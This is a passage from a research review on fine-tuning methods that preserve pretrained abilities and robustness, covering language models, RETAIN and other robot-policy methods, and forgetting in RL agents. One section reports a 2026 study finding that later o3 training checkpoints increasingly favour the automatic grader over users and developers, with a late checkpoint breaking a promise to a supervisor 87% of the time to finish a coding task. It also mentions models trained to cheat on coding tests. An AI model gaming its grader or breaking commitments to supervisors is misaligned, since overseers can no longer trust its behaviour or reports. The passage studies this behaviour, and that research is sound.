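If ordinary training on a model's own answers preserves its abilities, a robust method needs to outperform both that training and a well-tuned supervised baseline. The repair methods that Abro and Tahir compared all dealt with damage from supervised fine-tuning, so their gains might shrink if the original training had caused less. Similarly, in the CLIP results, mixing helped most where fine-tuning had caused the most damage.

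Developers cannot always use reinforcement learning, because it needs a way to score answers and a model that sometimes succeeds. It also takes more compute, because the model must keep writing new answers. Explicit penalties are still useful when training on fixed examples. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combines a KL penalty with replay of text similar to the model's earlier training data. Its weaker penalty cut forgetting more than sevenfold without slowing learning, and its stronger one almost eliminated forgetting but gave slightly worse results on the new task.

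These findings give some support to the view that preservation is general, because they cover language models, a robot model and a small network rather than CLIP classifiers. But they concern performance on old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether the mathematics model could solve unfamiliar kinds of problem, which would be the counterpart of accuracy under shift.

### What retention scores leave out

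Retention scores can mislead because they average over only the abilities that researchers choose to test. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the loss appeared on tasks where the model had to write something, such as code, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A test suite of mostly multiple-choice questions would have missed much of the loss.

A model's behaviour can also change while its score stays stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a model to write programs, using a loose reward for one and a strict reward for the other. The loose reward checked programs only on small inputs, so slow programs could pass, while the strict reward also used large inputs. Interpolating from the loosely trained weights to the strictly trained ones barely changed the share of hard problems solved, at both 7 and 32 billion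 parameters. But fewer programs failed because they were slow, and more failed because they gave wrong answers. Over a wider range of weight mixtures, including some beyond the two trained models, 47% of the hard problems were solvable with some mixtures and not others.

Benchmarks reveal even less about why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They asked whether the model was trying to satisfy users and developers or the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers. The two aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what developers want, much as running to the right and seeking the coin did in CoinRun.

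To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented memos, articles and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then measured

(rate of a style when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate of the same style when users prefer it and the grader does not)

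A positive difference means the model favors the grader's preferences. The preferences appear in training documents because a model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

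In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped the two goals, the rate was 9%. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A benchmark that scored only finished code would have given a higher score to the copy that broke its promise more often.

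The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The extra fine-tuning may also have changed the models in unintended ways. However, the method usually identified the right authority in models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular one. It also detected a stronger tendency to please the grader in two models that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tests.

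These results do not contradict *RL's Razor*, which measured abilities after training on single tasks. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether a KL penalty or weight averaging would slow the trend. A KL penalty alone may not prevent it, because the penalty compares outputs on training prompts. Where the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval can give exactly the same outputs as one that shares the developers' aims.

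## Robot and game-playing policies

The actions of robots and game-playing agents affect what they see next. If a robot drops a plate, it has to continue from there, whereas a classifier that mislabels one photograph can still label the next one correctly.

### Vision-language-action models

Most recent robot studies use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. OpenVLA, the robot model in *RL's Razor*, is one example. These models usually have a vision encoder, a language model and an action expert, which outputs the movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web, train it further on demonstrations of many robot tasks, and then fine-tune it for a particular job. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), they mostly fine-tune by imitation, training the model to copy the demonstrator's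 actions.

Small chances of error add up over an attempt. Suppose a robot makes 15 movements a second and checks its cameras after every eight. In 30 seconds it makes about 56 decisions. If each decision has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, the robot succeeds 57% of the time. At 2%, it succeeds 32% of the time.

One mistake makes the next more likely, because it can put the robot's arm in a position that no demonstration covered. A robot can therefore cause its own distribution shift, even in a familiar scene.

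### RETAIN

In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied WiSE-FT to vision-language-action models, one new task at a time, calling the method RETAIN. A second version of RETAIN also replays some pretraining demonstrations during fine-tuning.

The researchers taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard, using about 50 demonstrations, and to put a plate in a drying rack, using about 100. They recorded all the demonstrations for each task in a single environment. They tested the policies in familiar scenes, in scenes with new backgrounds, objects or camera angles, and on old tasks. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA, replay without mixing, and fine-tuning with the language model frozen.

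The baselines scored 70–80% in familiar scenes but averaged only 30–50% in changed scenes. RETAIN scored over 60% there on the plate task and close to 80% on the whiteboard task, about the same as its whiteboard score in familiar scenes. It also matched the pretrained model on old tasks, in 44 trials covering 17 instructions. Adding replay improved RETAIN on almost every test.

The real-robot scores include partial credit, which probably favours RETAIN. For example, picking up the eraser earns 20%, and a policy gets 100% only if it erases at least 90% of the text. Yadav and colleagues observed that policies from ordinary fine-tuning usually either finished the task or failed completely, whereas RETAIN's usually completed at least part of it. Counting only finished tasks might therefore shrink RETAIN's lead.

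The evidence is also thin. It covers two real tasks, with three changed scenes for each and ten trials per evaluation, so one extra success can add 10 points to a score. The researchers chose α from three values using one of the changed scenes and tested it on the other two. They chose how long to run ordinary fine-tuning based on results in familiar scenes, so RETAIN's tuning used a little information about the shift that the baseline's did not.

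Poor tuning of the baseline seems a less likely explanation here than in some of the CLIP studies. Yadav and colleagues tried several learning rates and training lengths on one simulated task. Lower learning rates kept more of the old abilities but gave worse results in changed scenes.

### What RETAIN's gain depends on

If RETAIN works by drawing on pretrained abilities, it should help more when pretraining was broader. Yadav and colleagues tested this on the plate task with three starting policies, one pretrained on 20,000 demonstrations, one on 76,000, and one on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. RETAIN's advantage over replay alone grew with the amount of pretraining data in changed scenes, but the amount made little difference in familiar scenes.

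The gains were smaller in LIBERO, a robot simulator, where the starting policy had learned from only 5,300 demonstrations. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the narrower pretraining, though the simulated tasks were also easier and left less room for improvement in familiar scenes.

In LIBERO, mixing only the language model's weights, while the vision encoder and action expert kept their fine-tuned weights, worked about as well as mixing all the weights. On the real robot, freezing the language model during fine-tuning did not bring the same benefit, so its weights seem to need to change, but by less than ordinary fine-tuning changes them.

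Mixtures close to the pretrained model scored near zero on the new LIBERO tasks. The best mixtures put 70% to 90% of the weight on the fine-tuned model, and they did better in changed scenes than the fine-tuned model alone. WiSE-FT can therefore help even when the starting model cannot do the task, which loosens the earlier condition that the starting model must be usable. However, the pretrained LIBERO policy could already do 117 other tasks, many of which involved picking up and putting down similar objects, so it had relevant skills.

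Yadav and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on two tasks in sequence, first plates and then the whiteboard. After each task, they averaged the weights from before and after that round of fine-tuning. The final policy did better than replay alone on both tasks, in familiar and changed scenes. The second round started from the first average, so the second averaging step halved the new weight changes and left the earlier ones in place.

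### Independent tests in 2026

In *Domain Arithmetic*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested RETAIN as a way to adapt a policy to a new camera position. They started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that had already learned 40 LIBERO tasks. They fine-tuned it on five demonstrations filmed from the new position, one from each of five scenes, and tested it on all 40 tasks from that position. The table gives success rates in per cent.

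| Camera movement | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 88.3 | 43.4 | 87.4 |
| Medium | 63.9 | 33.3 | 72.4 |
| Large | 11.3 | 17.8 | 48.9 |
| Average | 54.5 | 31.5 | 69.6 |

With the large camera movement, the mixture succeeded almost half the time, although neither of the two models it combined reached 20%. This is strong evidence that mixing can do more than recover the performance of the better model. With another model, π0-FAST, RETAIN averaged 76.5%, compared with 62.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.4% before fine-tuning.

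The benefit did not appear on a real robot arm, where RETAIN succeeded in 48.3% of attempts and ordinary fine-tuning in 51.7%, a difference of two attempts out of 60. Kang and colleagues' own method succeeded in 81.7%. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on a task filmed from the old camera position and another on the same task filmed from the new one. It then adds roughly the difference between the two weight changes to the original model. Taking the difference should remove most of what is specific to that task.

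In *PriorVLA*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in RoboTwin, a simulator of a two-armed robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 separately on six tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. The changed scenes had new backgrounds, clutter, different lighting and a slightly different table height.

| Method | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 33.7 |
| LoRA | 78.7 | 26.0 |
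| RETAIN (α = 0.95) | 54.5 | 32.2 |
| RETAIN (α = 0.98) | 61.5 | 36.7 |
| PriorVLA | 77.3 | 48.3 |

At best, RETAIN gained 3.0 points in changed scenes and lost 4.7 in familiar ones. Mixing in just 5% of the pretrained weights (α = 0.95) lowered success in familiar scenes by 11.7 points, to 54.5%. This is a failure of linear connectivity, because a straight line between the two models' scores would give 62.9% at that α even if the pretrained model never succeeded.

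Longer training may be the reason. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned for between 500 and about 10,000 steps, while Guo and colleagues used 30,000, which probably moved the weights further. RETAIN also barely helped with entirely new tasks. After fine-tuning on ten LIBERO tasks, it averaged 9.3% on 30 others, compared with 8.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

PriorVLA instead preserves the pretrained model by running a frozen copy of the pretrained action expert beside the one being trained. The trained expert can use the frozen copy's internal features. In a separate set of runs, PriorVLA scored 49% in changed scenes, compared with 33% for ordinary fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues gave the frozen copy random weights, the score was still 43%, so the pretrained action features accounted for only 6 of the 16 points. PriorVLA also freezes most of the vision-language part, which may explain some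 of the other 10 points.

In *RAFT* (2026), a method that adds a stage of training on reasoning data scored higher than both RETAIN and ordinary fine-tuning on two simulated tasks under shift. Like RETAIN, *χ₀* (2026) merges the weights of robot policies, but it chooses the mixture using recordings of recoveries from mistakes. These recordings cover situations a policy meets after its own errors, which ordinary demonstrations tend to miss.

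### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

Unlike RETAIN's policies, an agent trained by reinforcement learning collects its own data, so it can lose a skill because it no longer reaches the situations that need it. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can already pick up an object but must now open a drawer first. While the robot practises opening the drawer, it never reaches the object, and the new training overwrites the old skill.

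They studied this in three settings:

- **NetHack**, a game set in randomly generated dungeons. The pretrained policy had learned to imitate the best available game-playing program, but it rarely got past the first level.
- **Montezuma's Revenge**, a game of connected rooms full of traps. The pretrained policy had practised only from Room 7 onwards, and fine-tuning started from the first room.
- **A robot sequence**, in which a simulated arm must hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a peg and push another object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two steps.

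The study compared ordinary fine-tuning with four ways to retain skills. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to important weights, and episodic memory replays old experience. The other two methods penalise KL divergence from the pretrained policy. Behavioural cloning applies this penalty in situations stored from pretraining, while kickstarting applies it in situations the current policy meets. Kickstarting therefore resembles the KL penalty developers use with language models.

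The table gives average NetHack scores.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 776 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed nearly all of the pretrained policy's skill, while kickstarting doubled the policy's score. Part of the gap could be due to a bonus for varied actions, which ordinary fine-tuning included and the runs with retention methods did not. EWC's weak result fits the evidence from language models that limiting changes in outputs works better than limiting changes in weights.

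Kickstarting failed in the other two settings because it also made the policy imitate the pretrained one in early stages that pretraining had not covered. Behavioural cloning worked best in both. In Montezuma's Revenge, it kept the success rate in Room 7 stable, while under ordinary fine-tuning the rate fell and never fully recovered. In the robot sequence, the policy fine-tuned with behavioural cloning completed all four steps 80% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. A penalty therefore has to apply in situations where the pretrained policy is worth copying.

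Wołczyk and colleagues measured success on the task used for fine-tuning, so their main results don't cover old tasks or distribution shift. NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, but it does so in both training and testing, so the new dungeons aren't a distribution shift. The experiments show that preserving skills can help an agent learn a new task, not that it makes the agent robust.

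These collapses seem to conflict with *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning caused little forgetting, including on a robot task. Size and pretraining may explain the difference, since Wołczyk and colleagues used small networks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large vision-language-action models forget little when reinforcement learning teaches them one task after another. This result depended on a large pretrained model, LoRA-style updates and training on the policy's own actions, and forgetting became severe when any one of them was removed.

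Forgetting is common when large robot models learn by imitation. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting after fine-tuning on a series of real-world tasks. However, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that replaying a small amount of old data can prevent most forgetting, and sometimes all of it. No one seems to have repeated the NetHack comparison with newer methods.

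### Which goal a policy pursues

Success rates, like accuracy scores, are weak evidence about a policy's goals. A test of goals needs the kind of shift that *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes, in which the intended goal and a substitute almost always favour the same behaviour in training but mostly favour different behaviour in testing, as in CoinRun.

RETAIN's changed scenes were not designed to separate goals, and the scores do not show why an attempt failed. In one failure, the robot picked up the eraser and dropped it on the whiteboard instead of wiping. The pretrained weights may have brought back a habit of picking things up and putting them down, or the robot may have wiped badly. Similarly, *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that a policy fine-tuned only on picking up objects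 scored 0% at placing them. That score does not show whether the policy had lost the skill or was ignoring the instruction.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the closest test of goals. Brown and Young used reinforcement learning to train small agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects.

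The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and could then predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new one, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences.

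Brown and Young used only ordinary further training. A method that kept the agents closer to their first-stage weights would probably preserve more of their earlier preferences, whether or not those were intended. Researchers could test this in the same mazes with little compute by mixing the weights from the two stages and recording which object each mixture reaches. But the agents were small and had no broad pretraining, so the results might not carry over to large robot models.

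There seems to be no published test of whether weight interpolation, a KL penalty or any other robust fine-tuning method changes which goal a control policy pursues under distribution shift. In robotics, the closest work is *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) and *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which study whether fine-tuned policies still follow instructions. A policy that ignores a new instruction and repeats its training task is, in a simple sense, pursuing the wrong goal, so these tests could be extended to compare robust fine-tuning methods.
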